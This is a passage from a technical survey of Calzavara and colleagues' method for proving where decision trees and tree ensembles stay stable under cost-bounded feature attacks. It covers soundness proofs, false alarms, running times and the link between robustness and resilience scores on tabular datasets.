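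Most of the proof is devoted to a lemma about the annotations. A node is well annotated if, for every input $x$ and every altered version $z$ that passes through the node, the node's list contains a symbolic attack with $x$ in the before box, $z$ in the after box, and the smallest cost at which $x$ can be made to get there. The lemma is that if the root of a tree is well annotated, the algorithm makes all the other nodes well annotated too.

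The proof is by induction on the tree's depth. A tree with only one node is well annotated by assumption. For a deeper tree, it is enough to show that the two children of the root are well annotated, because each child is the root of a shallower tree, to which the lemma already applies. Take an altered version $z$ that goes left, so $z_f \le v$. The root has a symbolic attack that covers $x$ and $z$, and there are four cases:

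- If the attacker hasn't yet paid for $f$ and $x_f \le v$, then $x$ goes left as well, and the symbolic attack that the algorithm keeps covers the pair at no extra cost.
- If the attacker hasn't yet paid for $f$ and $x_f > v$, then the attacker must have lowered $f$ by at most $\ell$. Hence $x_f$ is in $(v, v+\ell]$ and $z_f$ is in $(v-\ell, v]$, which are exactly the intervals in the new symbolic attack. The budget allows it, because $z$ is in $A(x)$ and its cost includes $c_f$.
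- If the attacker has already paid for $f$, then $x_f$ may lie on either side of $v$, which accounts for the last two cases. In both, $x_f \le v + \ell$, so trimming the before box at that value doesn't remove $x$.

The argument for the right child is the same with the directions reversed.

To get the theorem from the lemma, suppose $x$ reaches a leaf with one class and $z$ a leaf with another. The attacker may do nothing, so $x$ belongs to $A(x)$, and the first leaf must have a cost-0 symbolic attack with $x$ in its before box. The second leaf must have a symbolic attack with $x$ in its before box and $z$ in its after box. The cost of this attack is positive, because $x$ doesn't reach the second leaf without being changed. Both before boxes contain $x$, so comparing the leaves finds the two attacks.

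This last step relies on every change costing at least 1. If changing some feature cost 0, the comparison would skip its symbolic attacks, and the tree could look stable where it isn't. To model a free change, a user can give it a cost of 1, multiply all the other costs and the budget by a large number, and then add enough to the budget to cover the free changes.

### False alarms

Even though the analysis is sound, $U$ could contain symbolic attacks that cover no successful attack. Calzavara and colleagues conjecture that this does not happen for a single tree, which would make the analysis complete as well. They give no proof, arguing that single trees are rarely used in practice and that the result would not carry over to their analysis of ensembles.

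The conjecture would still hold if a box contained one unstable input and many stable ones. For ordinary attackers, whose attack interval for every feature includes 0, every input in a reported box is unstable, provided some input can reach each leaf. For each feature that the symbolic attack leaves alone, an input in the box already has a value that fits the target leaf. For each feature that it lowers, the trimming guarantees that the input's value is at most $\ell$ above the leaf's upper limit, so the attacker can lower it to exactly that limit. The same argument applies to raised features, and the changes together stay within the attacker's budget. The attacker can therefore reach the target leaf from every point of the box, so the reported region is exactly the unstable region.

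The conjecture fails for a more unusual attacker whose changes have a minimum size. Suppose there is only one feature, and any change must lower it by between 2 and 3. A tree predicts $+1$ up to 9.5, $-1$ from there up to 10, $+1$ from there up to 10.5, and $-1$ above that. The algorithm lists $(10, 10.5]$ as unstable because inputs there are close enough to be pushed below 10. But even the smallest permitted change takes them past the $-1$ leaf to 8.5 or lower, where the tree predicts $+1$. The soundness theorem still holds, because the error is to list a stable region as unstable, not to miss an unstable one.

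Calzavara and colleagues compared two robustness scores for 24 single trees on four datasets, one derived from the stable region and one from an exact verifier. The scores agreed to three decimal places for every tree.

The after boxes are less precise than the before boxes. For the move from leaf 4 to leaf 6, with a budget of 1, the algorithm reports $(10, 11] \times (4, 8]$ as the after box. But an attacker who has used the budget to change $x_1$ can't also change $x_2$, so $x_2$ must still be above 5. This imprecision doesn't affect the stable region, which depends only on the before boxes, but the analysis of ensembles uses the after boxes too.

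### Running time

Calzavara and colleagues used TREANT to train trees with depths from 3 to 15 on the Diabetes dataset. Running on 20 threads, the analysis always finished in less than a second. Diabetes has only 768 records, so even the deepest tree probably had a few hundred leaves at most, far fewer than the 32,768 that a depth of 15 allows.

Larger trees should also be manageable. If the budget allows only one change, a node at depth $m$ has at most $m+1$ symbolic attacks, one for reaching the node without any change and one for each threshold above it the attacker could have crossed. Comparing $n$ leaves therefore takes at most about $n^2 m$ intersections. Larger budgets require more computation because the attacker can combine crossings. If the budget allows five changes of cost 1 each, a leaf at depth 15 could have up to 4,944 symbolic attacks.

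### Reading the result

The analysis returns a region of inputs rather than a list of features. Both features of the running tree can change a prediction, so a list would include both but would not show that neither can do so in 89% of the square. Freezing $x_2$ reduces the unstable area to 6, while freezing $x_1$ reduces it only to 40. An attacker with access to $x_2$ is therefore much more dangerous in this square than one with access only to $x_1$.

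The tree is stable at an input if the input lies in none of the unstable boxes. Checking a whole neighbourhood is no harder, because it only requires testing whether the neighbourhood overlaps any of the boxes. Writing out the stable region can take much more work than either check. Removing one box from the input space can leave two pieces for every feature, and removing the next box can cut up each of those pieces. Calzavara and colleagues point out in their later work on discrimination that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of boxes.

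They therefore search for short conditions that guarantee stability. The search starts with single inequalities taken from the edges of the unstable boxes, such as $x_2 \le 4$, and keeps those that exclude every unstable box. It then combines the remaining inequalities in pairs, then in threes, and so on. It can stop at any time, because each condition it has found is valid by itself. For the running tree and a budget of 1, two rounds give the entire stable region:

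- $x_2 \le 4$
- $x_2 > 9$
- $x_1 \le 9$ and $x_2 > 6$
- $x_1 > 11$ and $x_2 \le 7$
- $x_1 \le 10$ and $x_2 > 8$
- $x_1 > 10$ and $x_2 \le 5$

Together the conditions cover 356 units of the square, all of it except the 44 unstable units. The last two conditions add only the two corners that become unstable when the attacker can change both features, so these two conditions no longer hold for a budget of 2.

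Real models need longer lists of conditions. One experiment used a forest of 13 trees of depth 6, trained on census data, and an attack that changed a person's recorded sex. Conditions with at most four inequalities covered more than 90% of the inputs outside the unstable boxes. The number of conditions grew exponentially as the search continued, but the ten most useful covered about 90% of the test set.

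## Extending the stability analysis to tree ensembles

Most models in use are ensembles, so the stability analysis has to work for them too. When trees vote, the ensemble's prediction depends only on the individual trees' predictions, so any successful attack on the ensemble must change the prediction of at least one tree.

Calzavara and colleagues use this fact to extend the single-tree results. They analyse each tree separately and collect the symbolic attacks into one list of candidates. Any input at which the ensemble is unstable lies in the before box of at least one candidate. But most candidates cover far too many inputs, because changing one tree's vote often leaves the outcome the same. If seven trees vote five to two, for example, the attacker has to flip at least two votes. The rest of the algorithm removes the parts of the candidates where the ensemble is stable.

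### Checking and splitting candidates

For each candidate, the algorithm works out which classes the ensemble can predict in the before box and in the after box. It uses the quick rule for votes, so a class is certain only if more than half of the trees each predict it throughout the box. There are three cases:

- If the ensemble is certain to predict the same class in both boxes, the algorithm discards the candidate.
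- If the boxes share a possible class but the prediction is uncertain in at least one of them, the ensemble may be stable in part of the before box. The algorithm splits the candidate into smaller ones and checks those later.
- If the boxes have no possible class in common, the algorithm marks the candidate as unstable and doesn't split it again.

VoTE's check for "pass", "fail" or "unsure" is similar, but it looks at one box at a time instead of a pair.

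The loop ends when no candidate can be refined further or when it reaches the round limit. It returns the marked candidates and any still undecided. The ensemble is stable at every input outside these candidates' before boxes.

To split a candidate, the algorithm picks a feature $f$ and a threshold $v$ inside the before box's interval for $f$. Suppose the attacker can move $f$ by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The algorithm cuts the before box at $v-\delta$, $v$ and $v+\delta$, which gives up to four pieces. If $f$ starts at or below $v-\delta$, or above $v+\delta$, no attack can move it across $v$, so a test of $f$ against $v$ has the same outcome before and after the attack in these outer pieces. In the two middle pieces, the attacker may be able to change the outcome.

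Each piece also needs its own after box. The algorithm cuts the old after box down to what the attacker could reach from the new before box if every feature could change by up to the permitted maximum.

Calzavara and colleagues' formula for the cuts works best when the attacker can move a feature equally far in both directions, as in their experiments. If the attacker can lower $f$ by up to $\ell$ and raise it by up to $u$, the formula gives cuts at $v-\ell$ and $v+u$. But the attacker can push an input across the threshold $v$ exactly when its value of $f$ lies in $(v-u, v]$ or $(v, v+\ell]$, so cuts at $v-u$ and $v+\ell$ would be more useful. The original cuts are still sound, but against an attacker who can only lower features, such as the spammer, they may leave many stable inputs undecided.

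### A vote of three trees

An ensemble of three trees, each with one test, predicts by majority vote. Tree A predicts $+1$ if $x_1 \le 10$, tree B if $x_1 \le 13$ and tree C if $x_2 \le 5$. Each predicts $-1$ otherwise. The ensemble predicts $+1$ when $x_1 \le 10$ and $-1$ when $x_1 > 13$, because A and B agree in both cases. When $10 < x_1 \le 13$, A and B cancel out and C decides the prediction. The attacker can change one feature by at most 1.

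Each tree gives two candidates, one for crossing its threshold in each direction. Take the one for raising $x_1$ past tree A's threshold:

$$(9, 10] \times \mathbb{R} \;\triangleright\; (10, 11] \times \mathbb{R}, \qquad \text{cost } 1.$$

In the before box, A and B both vote $+1$, so the ensemble is certain to predict $+1$. In the after box, A votes $-1$ and B votes $+1$, while C could vote either way because $x_2$ can have any value. The boxes share the class $+1$, so the algorithm splits the candidate. The only useful threshold is $x_2 = 5$, which gives cuts at 4, 5 and 6:

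| $x_2$ before | $x_2$ after | Prediction before | Prediction after | Algorithm's verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\le 4$ | $\le 5$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | Discarded | Stable |
| $(4, 5]$ | $(3, 6]$ | $+1$ | Either | Undecided | Stable |
| $(5, 6]$ | $(4, 7]$ | $+1$ | Either | Undecided | Unstable |
| $> 6$ | $> 5$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | Marked unstable | Unstable |

In the first piece, C still votes $+1$ after the attack, so B and C outvote A. In the last piece, C votes $-1$, as A does. The algorithm can't settle the two middle pieces, because no cut point lies inside them, so both remain in the result.

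This is correct for $x_2$ in $(5, 6]$, where C already votes $-1$ and the attacker only has to raise $x_1$ past 10. For $x_2$ in $(4, 5]$, it is a false alarm. The after box lets $x_2$ rise to 6, which would flip C's vote, but the attacker has already used the whole budget on $x_1$. Raising only $x_1$ leaves B and C voting $+1$, and raising only $x_2$ leaves A and B voting $+1$, so the model is stable there. The result still includes the piece as possibly unstable.

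We can repeat this for all six candidates on the square from 0 to 20. Before any splitting, they cover 112 of the 400 units of area. The loop marks 40 units as unstable, leaves 6 undecided and discards the rest. The truly unstable area is 44 units, made up of the 40 marked units and 4 of the undecided ones. It equals the unstable area for the running tree only by coincidence. The other two undecided units are false alarms, one in $(9, 10] \times (4, 5]$ and one in $(13, 14] \times (5, 6]$. With a budget of 2, the attacker could change both features and succeed in both squares, so the marked and undecided units together would be exactly the unstable area.

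The marked area contains no false alarms in this example, or in any case with two classes and an attacker who may leave any feature unchanged. Such an attacker can reach the after box from every input in the before box, and the ensemble is certain to predict a different class there. The marked candidates therefore give a lower bound on the unstable region, and the marked and undecided candidates together give an upper bound.

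### Why false alarms occur

The false alarm in the example arises because the algorithm ignores cost when it computes the after box for a piece. A more careful split could avoid this by recording which features the attacker has already changed for each candidate, and keeping every other feature fixed whenever the remaining budget is too small to change it. In the example, $x_2$ would then stay in $(4, 5]$, C would vote $+1$ and the algorithm would discard the piece. This split would also remove the other false alarm, but it would make no difference for an $L_\infty$ attacker, whose budget covers every feature.

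The quick rule for votes causes other false alarms, and splitting can't always remove them. Suppose an ensemble has five trees:

- Two always predict $+1$.
- One predicts $+1$ if $x_1 \le 10$ and $-1$ otherwise.
- One always predicts the opposite of that tree.
- One predicts $+1$ if $x_2 \le 5$ and $-1$ otherwise.

At least three trees vote $+1$ at every input, so the model is stable everywhere. Now suppose the attacker can change both features by up to 1. The candidate that raises $x_2$ past 5 includes a piece with $x_1$ in $(9, 10]$ and $x_2$ in $(4, 5]$, whose after box contains points on both sides of $x_1 = 10$. The rule counts only two certain votes for $+1$ there, because it doesn't account for the third vote that one of the two opposed trees must supply. Further splitting doesn't help, because the algorithm cuts only at points inside the before box, and none are left.

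Better rules could remove both kinds of false alarm in these small examples, but no fast algorithm can remove all false alarms for every ensemble unless P equals NP. Cazzaro (2023) notes in *Data-Independent Verification of Robustness and Fairness of Tree-Based Classifiers* that finding the exact stable region is NP-hard because checking even a single input is NP-hard.

Calzavara and colleagues expect a complete analysis to be feasible for some restricted attackers, such as one who can change only a single yes-or-no feature, like a person's recorded sex. Because this attacker can't change the other features, every cut on them applies equally to the before and after boxes. Once the algorithm has made all the cuts, every tree's vote is certain in both boxes, so the algorithm can discard or mark every remaining piece. If the loop runs to the end, the result is exact.

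### Soundness and stopping early

The soundness theorem is the same as for single trees, with the ensemble in place of the tree: the symbolic attacks in the result cover every successful attack. It needs two conditions:

- The rule for boxes never excludes a class that the ensemble can predict there.
- Splitting never loses an attack. If a candidate's boxes contain $x$ and an altered version $z$ that the attacker can make from it, the boxes of at least one piece contain both.

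The proof shows that the list of marked and unmarked candidates covers every successful attack at every stage. This is true at the start because a successful attack changes the prediction of some tree, and the single-tree theorem provides a symbolic attack that covers it. Each of the three steps preserves this coverage. The algorithm discards a candidate only if the ensemble predicts a single class throughout both boxes, so the candidate can't cover a successful attack. Splitting preserves coverage by the second condition, and marking preserves it because marked candidates stay in the result.

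Since coverage holds at every stage, the loop can stop at any time and still give a sound result. Stopping early only leaves more stable inputs among the undecided ones. In the three-tree example, stopping before the first split would flag 112 units instead of 46.

The order of splitting therefore matters when time is short. Calzavara and colleagues keep the candidates in a priority queue and by default split only the first 5% in each round. Candidates that come from the fewest splits go first, so that the algorithm doesn't spend all its time on one difficult region. Among candidates with equally many splits, those with the fewest trees whose vote is uncertain in the before box go first, since they should be the easiest to settle. In the three-tree example, the candidates from A and B would come first, because only C's vote is uncertain in their before boxes, whereas the candidates from C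 start with two uncertain trees.

The 5% limit also slows the growth of the list. A split replaces one candidate with at most four, so the list grows by at most about 15% per round, though it could still double in five rounds.

Threads can check different candidates in parallel, because each check needs only the candidate and the trees. The program assigns the ordered candidates to the threads in turn, so that no thread gets most of the difficult ones.

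### Running times

Calzavara and colleagues timed the analysis on ensembles of depth-3 trees trained on the Diabetes data with TREANT. With 20 threads, it took seconds on 9 trees and about 16 minutes on 17. Such trees have at most eight leaves, so adding eight trees can multiply the number of leaf combinations by $8^8$, or nearly 17 million. The running time grew by a factor of about a thousand at most, so the method avoids most of the combinations. The growth is still steep, and if the time doubled with each further tree, 30 trees would take about three months.

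Stopping the loop early makes it more practical to analyse larger ensembles. On the model with 17 trees, the share of test inputs that the analysis could prove robust rose considerably over the first 120 rounds, then levelled off well before the loop finished. The experiment used only one small dataset, so 120 rounds may not be enough for other models.

The attacker's budget affected running time less than the number of trees did. On an ensemble of 11 trees, running times ranged from about 12 to 40 seconds as the budget rose from 1 to 5 features. This may be partly because the trees are shallow. A path through a tree of depth 3 tests at most three features, so a budget above 3 adds no new symbolic attacks. The budget could matter more with deeper trees.

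Preliminary experiments also suggested that the analysis might not scale to large, complex data such as images of digits with 784 features, although Calzavara and colleagues give no running times. A verifier for one image can use that image to settle the outcome of many tests at once, but this analysis has no original input. A candidate restricts only features that its own tree tests, so at first it allows any value for all the others. The algorithm then has to split the candidate at thresholds from the other trees.

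The difficulty of the analysis also depends on which features the attack can change. In their work on discrimination, Calzavara and colleagues ran the analysis on forests trained on patients' health data, which had 103 features after encoding. The attack changed only the recorded sex, which makes the problem much easier. A tree that doesn't test this feature produces no candidates, and splitting on any other feature gives two pieces instead of four.

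The analysis has to run only once for each model and threat model, and its result applies to any number of test sets. A 16-minute run is therefore reasonable for a model that will be used for months, but slow for comparing hundreds of models during training.

### Boosted trees

The 2022 program covers only two-class models that use majority voting. Its analysis therefore applies to a scikit-learn forest only if the deployed forest uses majority voting instead of the library's usual averaging.

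The same approach should work in principle for additive ensembles such as XGBoost's. A sum can change only if some tree's output changes, so the single-tree results can still supply the candidates. The rule for boxes would need to add each tree's smallest and largest possible outputs instead of counting votes. The soundness proof would still apply, since it only requires that the rule never exclude a possible class.

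The analysis would probably take longer for boosted trees than for voting trees. Two leaves that favour the same class usually hold different values in a boosted tree, so moving between them also changes the sum. The analysis compares 32 ordered pairs of leaves in a voting tree with four leaves for each class, but it would have to compare all 56 in a boosted tree with eight different leaf values. Boosted models also often have hundreds of trees, whereas the largest timed experiment used 17.

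Calzavara and colleagues left boosted trees for future work in 2022, and Cazzaro still listed them as future work in late 2023. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* covers boosted models but proves robustness only at given inputs. No one seems to have extended the stability analysis to boosted trees yet.

If the attacker can set certain features freely, VoTE's exhaustive list of constant-output boxes gives another way to analyse a boosted model without test data, at least for small ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues propose comparing these boxes in pairs. If two boxes have different predictions and their intervals overlap on every feature the attacker can't change, the attacker can move some inputs from one box to the other. They would flag both boxes in full, but only inputs whose fixed features lie in the overlap are affected, so trimming the boxes to the overlap would be more precise.

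## Estimating robustness and resilience from the stable region

The stability analysis returns a list of unstable boxes, and the model is provably stable everywhere outside them. Call this proven part of the stable region $S'$. For a single tree and an ordinary attacker, $S'$ is the whole stable region. For an ensemble it may be smaller, because some of the boxes may be false alarms. Calzavara and colleagues use $S'$ to compute two scores on a test set $D$:

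$$\hat r(g,D)=\frac{|\{x\in D : g(x)=f(x),\ x\in S'\}|}{|D|}, \qquad \hat R(g,D)=\frac{|\{x\in D : g(x)=f(x),\ N(x)\subseteq S'\}|}{|D|}.$$

The score $\hat r$ is a lower bound on the robustness score $r$, because a model is robust wherever it is both correct and stable. Similarly, $\hat R$ is a lower bound on the resilience score $R$. The original definition of $\hat R$ also requires a separate verifier to prove the model robust at $x$. This step is unnecessary with box neighbourhoods, because $x$ belongs to $N(x)$, so the model is stable at $x$ whenever all of $N(x)$ lies in $S'$.

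Computing the bounds only requires comparing intervals. Take the input $(5, 6.2)$ in the running tree, with correct class $-1$, an attacker who can change one feature by at most 1, and neighbours within 0.5. The attacker can lower $x_2$ only to 5.2, still above the threshold of 5, so the tree is robust at this input. The neighbourhood runs from 4.5 to 5.5 in $x_1$ and from 5.7 to 6.7 in $x_2$. It overlaps the unstable box with $x_1 \le 10$ and $x_2$ in $(5, 6]$, so the tree is not resilient there. For example, the attacker can move the neighbour $(5, 5.9)$ to $(5, 4.9)$, where the tree predicts $+1$.

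False alarms can lower $\hat R$ more than $\hat r$. In the vote of three trees, the analysis wrongly flagged the square $(9, 10] \times (4, 5]$. The input $(8.8, 4.4)$ lies outside this square, so it still counts towards $\hat r$ if the prediction is correct. But its neighbourhood extends to $x_1 = 9.3$ and overlaps the square, so it doesn't count towards $\hat R$, even though the ensemble is stable at every neighbour.

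### Results on four datasets

Calzavara and colleagues computed both bounds for 24 single trees and 24 ensembles of 5, 7 or 9 trees. They trained half of the models with scikit-learn and half with TREANT. As before, the attacker could change one feature by up to $\delta$.

They compared $\hat r$ with the exact robustness score $r$, using a verifier from their earlier work. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the verifier, which tries every relevant threshold for every set of features that the attacker can change. For single trees, $\hat r$ equalled $r$. For the standard ensembles, it was 0.005 to 0.026 too low, with an average gap of about 0.02. For the TREANT ensembles, the average gap was below 0.01.

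There was no exact resilience score to compare with $\hat R$, so they searched for real failures in the 100 synthetic test sets of random neighbours they had already used. If the model failed at any of an input's sampled neighbours, that neighbour went into a new, "most unlucky" test set. The robustness score on this set is $\bar r$.

If each neighbour keeps the class label of the original input, the true resilience score lies between $\hat R$ and $\bar r$. As shown earlier, under this condition, replacing test inputs with their neighbours can't lower the robustness score below $R$ if the attacker can change any of the features.

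The table gives the results for ensembles of seven trees.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Training | $r$ | $\hat r$ | $\bar r$ | $\hat R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.01 | Standard | 0.649 | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.623 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | TREANT | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.675 | 0.662 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.01 | Standard | 0.686 | 0.666 | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.01 | TREANT | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.698 | 0.697 |
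| Breast cancer | 0.05 | Standard | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.881 |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | TREANT | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.874 |
| Sensorless | 0.03 | Standard | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.935 | 0.912 |
| Sensorless | 0.03 | TREANT | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

On Cod-RNA, for example, the standard model's resilience score is between 0.612 and 0.640, below its robustness score of 0.686. Such failures were easy to find. For a standard Sensorless ensemble of five trees, fewer than 20 synthetic sets lowered the robustness score by about 0.05.

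Calzavara and colleagues conclude that $\bar r$ is much closer to $\hat R$ than to $r$ in the vast majority of cases, so $\hat R$ is not overly pessimistic. This holds for all the TREANT ensembles, but $\bar r$ is closer to $\hat R$ for only seven of the twelve standard ones. The largest gap is on Breast cancer, where sampling neighbours revealed no failures beyond those at the original inputs, yet $\hat R$ is 0.045 below $r$, a difference of about six test inputs. Either the analysis raised false alarms near these inputs, or 100 random samples missed the neighbours that fail.

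The bounds are much tighter for single trees, where $\hat R$ and $\bar r$ never differ by more than 0.004. These are the results for trees of depth 5 on two of the datasets:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | $r$ | $\bar r$ | $\hat R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Standard | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer | TREANT | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Sensorless | Standard | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
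| Sensorless | TREANT | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

The standard Sensorless tree has a high score of 0.933, but an unlucky choice of neighbours lowers it to 0.401. No other choice could lower it much further, because the lower bound is 0.399. The seven-tree TREANT ensemble on the same data scores at least 0.993 for every choice of neighbours.

However, TREANT does not guarantee resilience. On Sensorless, the TREANT tree of depth 5 is far less robust than the standard one but more resilient. On Breast cancer, the TREANT tree is more robust but less resilient. One possible reason is that training against a fixed attack size can leave thresholds just outside the attacker's reach, so that a small shift in the input brings them within reach.

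### Resilience as robustness at a larger radius

The definitions alone imply that resilience is equivalent to robustness at a larger limit. A version of this equivalence also holds for attackers with smaller budgets.

Suppose the attacker can move all features at once, each by up to $d > 0$, and the neighbourhood is a box of half-width $e$. Then a model is resilient at $x$ exactly when it is robust at $x$ against an attacker who can move every feature by up to $d + e$.

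If the model is robust at $x$ for the limit $d+e$, then it is stable at every neighbour of $x$. An attacker who starts from a neighbour can't get further than $d+e$ from $x$ on any feature, so the prediction stays the same as at $x$.

For the other direction, suppose the model is resilient at $x$, and let $y$ be any input within $d+e$ of $x$ on every feature. We need to show that $x$ and $y$ get the same prediction.

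1. Move each feature of $x$ towards its value in $y$, by at most $e$. This gives a neighbour $z$, and every feature of $z$ is now within $d$ of its value in $y$. The attacker can therefore turn $z$ into $y$. The model is stable at $z$, so $z$ and $y$ get the same prediction.
2. Walk from $x$ to $z$ in equal steps that change no feature by more than $d$. If $e = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, three steps are enough. Every stop lies in the neighbourhood box, so by the earlier small-steps argument $x$ and $z$ get the same prediction.

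The tree is not resilient at $(5, 6.2)$ with $d = 1$ and $e = 0.5$. The larger limit is 1.5, so the attacker can lower $x_2$ to 4.7, where the tree predicts $+1$.

The first direction is an instance of the general fact that when an input moves, its distance from the decision boundary changes by at most the distance moved. So if the boundary is more than $d+e$ away from $x$, it is more than $d$ away from every point within $e$ of $x$. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) uses the same general fact in a proof about neural networks.

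For this kind of attacker, a plot of the robustness score against the attack limit also gives the resilience score for every neighbourhood size. If a solver finds the exact smallest successful change for each input, running it once per input is enough to draw the whole curve.

The check is slightly different for an attacker who can change only one feature. Starting from a neighbour of $x$, this attacker can end up as far as $d+e$ from $x$ on one feature, but only $e$ away on the others. The set of reachable inputs is therefore a union of boxes, one per feature, each widened to $d+e$ on its own feature. The model is resilient at $x$ exactly when it classifies $x$ correctly and makes the same prediction throughout these boxes. The proof is the same, except that the walk from $x$ to $z$ changes one feature at a time.

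At $(5, 6.2)$ there are two boxes to check:

- Widening $x_1$ gives $[3.5, 6.5] \times [5.7, 6.7]$, where the tree always predicts $-1$.
- Widening $x_2$ gives $[4.5, 5.5] \times [4.7, 7.7]$, where the tree predicts $+1$ for $x_2 \le 5$ and $-1$ above that.

The second box shows that the tree is not resilient. In general, the analysis of a cost-and-budget attacker needs one box for each maximal set of features that the budget covers. The argument also holds when the attacker can move a feature in only one direction. If spammers can only lower a feature, two neighbouring stops on the walk still get the same prediction, because the model is stable at the higher stop and the attacker can reach the lower stop from there.

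Any exact verifier that accepts a box can carry out these checks and so compute the exact resilience score. For a single tree, it is enough to pass the box down the tree, which takes linear time. For ensembles, the checks can be run with Silva, by Ranzato and Zanella, or with Veritas, by Devos and colleagues, if it runs to completion. Both handle boosted trees, which the stability analysis does not yet cover. The verifier in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* could also measure resilience against an $L_\infty$ attacker if it ran with the limit $d+e$.

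Calzavara and colleagues could therefore have computed the exact resilience scores they lacked, since their attacker could change any one feature and their neighbourhoods were boxes. Each Diabetes input would need 8 boxes and each Sensorless input 48. These checks are harder than ordinary ones for a one-feature attacker, and a verifier that only tries changes to one feature at a time can't do them, because every feature varies within each box. But the ensembles had only 5 to 9 trees of depth 3, and tools such as Silva have handled much larger ones.

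The widened boxes also help explain the Sensorless tree's fall from 0.933 to 0.401. Its attack size is 0.20 and its neighbourhood half-width is 0.03. For more than half of the test inputs, the tree withstands any change of up to 0.20 in one feature, but not a change of up to 0.23 combined with changes of up to 0.03 in the others. An ordinary robustness test at a few slightly larger attack sizes would probably have revealed this weakness.

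### When the attacker can't change some feature

The equivalence fails if the threat model freezes a feature but the neighbourhood lets it vary, as with the domain's age in the spam filter. In the running tree, suppose the attacker can change $x_1$ by up to 1 but can't change $x_2$, and neighbours again lie within 0.5. The input $(5, 5.2)$ has correct class $-1$. The attacker can't reach the threshold $x_1 = 10$ from any of its neighbours, so the tree is stable at all of them and counts as resilient at $(5, 5.2)$. Yet it predicts $-1$ at $(5, 5.2)$ and $+1$ at the neighbour $(5, 4.9)$. A robustness check with a limit of 1.5 on both features would fail because it would include this neighbour.

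Freezing $x_2$ in the larger check doesn't restore the equivalence. At $(8.8, 4.8)$, with correct class $+1$, the tree is robust against an attacker who can move $x_1$ by up to 1.5, since it predicts $+1$ on both sides of the threshold at $x_1 = 10$ when $x_2$ is 4.8. But the tree isn't resilient there, because it predicts $-1$ at the neighbour $(9.3, 5.2)$, and the attacker can raise $x_1$ to 10.3 to get $+1$.

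The walk in the proof fails in both cases because the attacker can't change $x_2$. An ordinary verifier can still give an exact answer if it first cuts the neighbourhood at the model's thresholds for the frozen features. Within each slice, the frozen features no longer affect the prediction, so the verifier only has to widen the other features and check that the prediction is constant. For $(5, 5.2)$ there are two slices, one with $x_2$ from 4.7 to 5, where the tree always predicts $+1$, and one with $x_2$ above 5 and up to 5.7, where it always predicts $-1$. The tree is therefore resilient. Each further frozen feature multiplies the number of slices, but a stable region computed in advance avoids this work.

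Resilience therefore means less when features are frozen. If the correct class at $(5, 4.9)$ is also $-1$, the tree misclassifies that point, and the spammer or fraudster doesn't need to change anything.

### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

The choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide whether a model looks safe. On the Diabetes dataset, Calzavara and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 for a TREANT ensemble of nine trees. The resilience bound fell steadily but stayed within 0.02 of $\bar r$, so the analysis was precise enough for any $\varepsilon$ in that range.

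Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set the neighbourhood size to half the smallest distance between two records of different classes, so that the neighbourhoods of different classes never overlap. A classifier could then in principle be right throughout every neighbourhood, so any loss of accuracy there is avoidable. They used this distance to test models with random noise rather than an attacker. The distance was 0.004 for a dataset with two features and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images.

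*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) reports the same distances for tabular data, with every feature scaled to the range from 0 to 1. The closest records of different classes were 0.11 apart in both the Diabetes and breast cancer data, so the rule gives a half-width of 0.055. In Spambase, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, the distance was only 0.000063. One unusual pair of emails would therefore reduce the half-width to about 0.00003 and make resilience almost identical to robustness. Counting the pairs with overlapping neighbourhoods, as suggested earlier, is more informative.

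The neighbourhood can't be as large against an attacker as against random noise. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that if a classifier makes different predictions at two inputs and is stable at both for a limit $\rho$, the inputs must be more than $2\rho$ apart. For an attacker who can move all features at once, resilience corresponds to $\rho = d + e$, so two inputs of different classes can both be resilient only if they are more than $2(d+e)$ apart.

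On Diabetes, with an attack size of 0.03, every record could be resilient only if the neighbourhood size is below 0.025. On Breast cancer, the attack size of 0.15 is too large even without a neighbourhood. The one-feature attacker in the 2022 experiments is weaker than the one assumed here, so the conflict there may be milder.

The neighbourhood should also contain inputs that could occur. The breast cancer data consist mostly of whole-number scores from 1 to 10, which are 0.11 apart after scaling. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the neighbourhood of a score contains no other score a doctor could have recorded. At least part of the drop from robustness to resilience on this dataset may therefore come from inputs that can't occur. For such features, a neighbourhood of one whole step would be easier to justify.

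### What the stable region is still good for

For attackers who can move every feature, the larger-radius check gives exact resilience scores without a stable region. The region is still useful for checking many inputs, because the stability analysis runs only once. After that, checking each input from a new test set or live traffic takes only interval comparisons. Changing the neighbourhood size doesn't require a new run either, because $S'$ doesn't depend on it. For large ensembles, though, verifying each input separately may be more practical.

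The same overlap test works for regions defined without a test set. In their work on discrimination, Calzavara and colleagues give the example of all customers with a monthly salary above $4,000. If no unstable box overlaps this region, changing a customer's recorded gender can't alter the decision for anyone in it.

Unlike a score of 0.401, the unstable boxes also show where a model is weak, because those that overlap the failing neighbourhoods identify the thresholds responsible. In the running example, the neighbourhood of $(5, 6.2)$ overlaps only the unstable box just above $x_2 = 5$, so that threshold is the one to examine. If most failures in a test set involve the same few boxes, a developer can collect more data there or have the model abstain on inputs in them. Calzavara and colleagues suggest as future work a boosting algorithm that would train additional trees to make the ensemble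 stable where it is weak.

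## Testing whether a set of features can ever change a prediction

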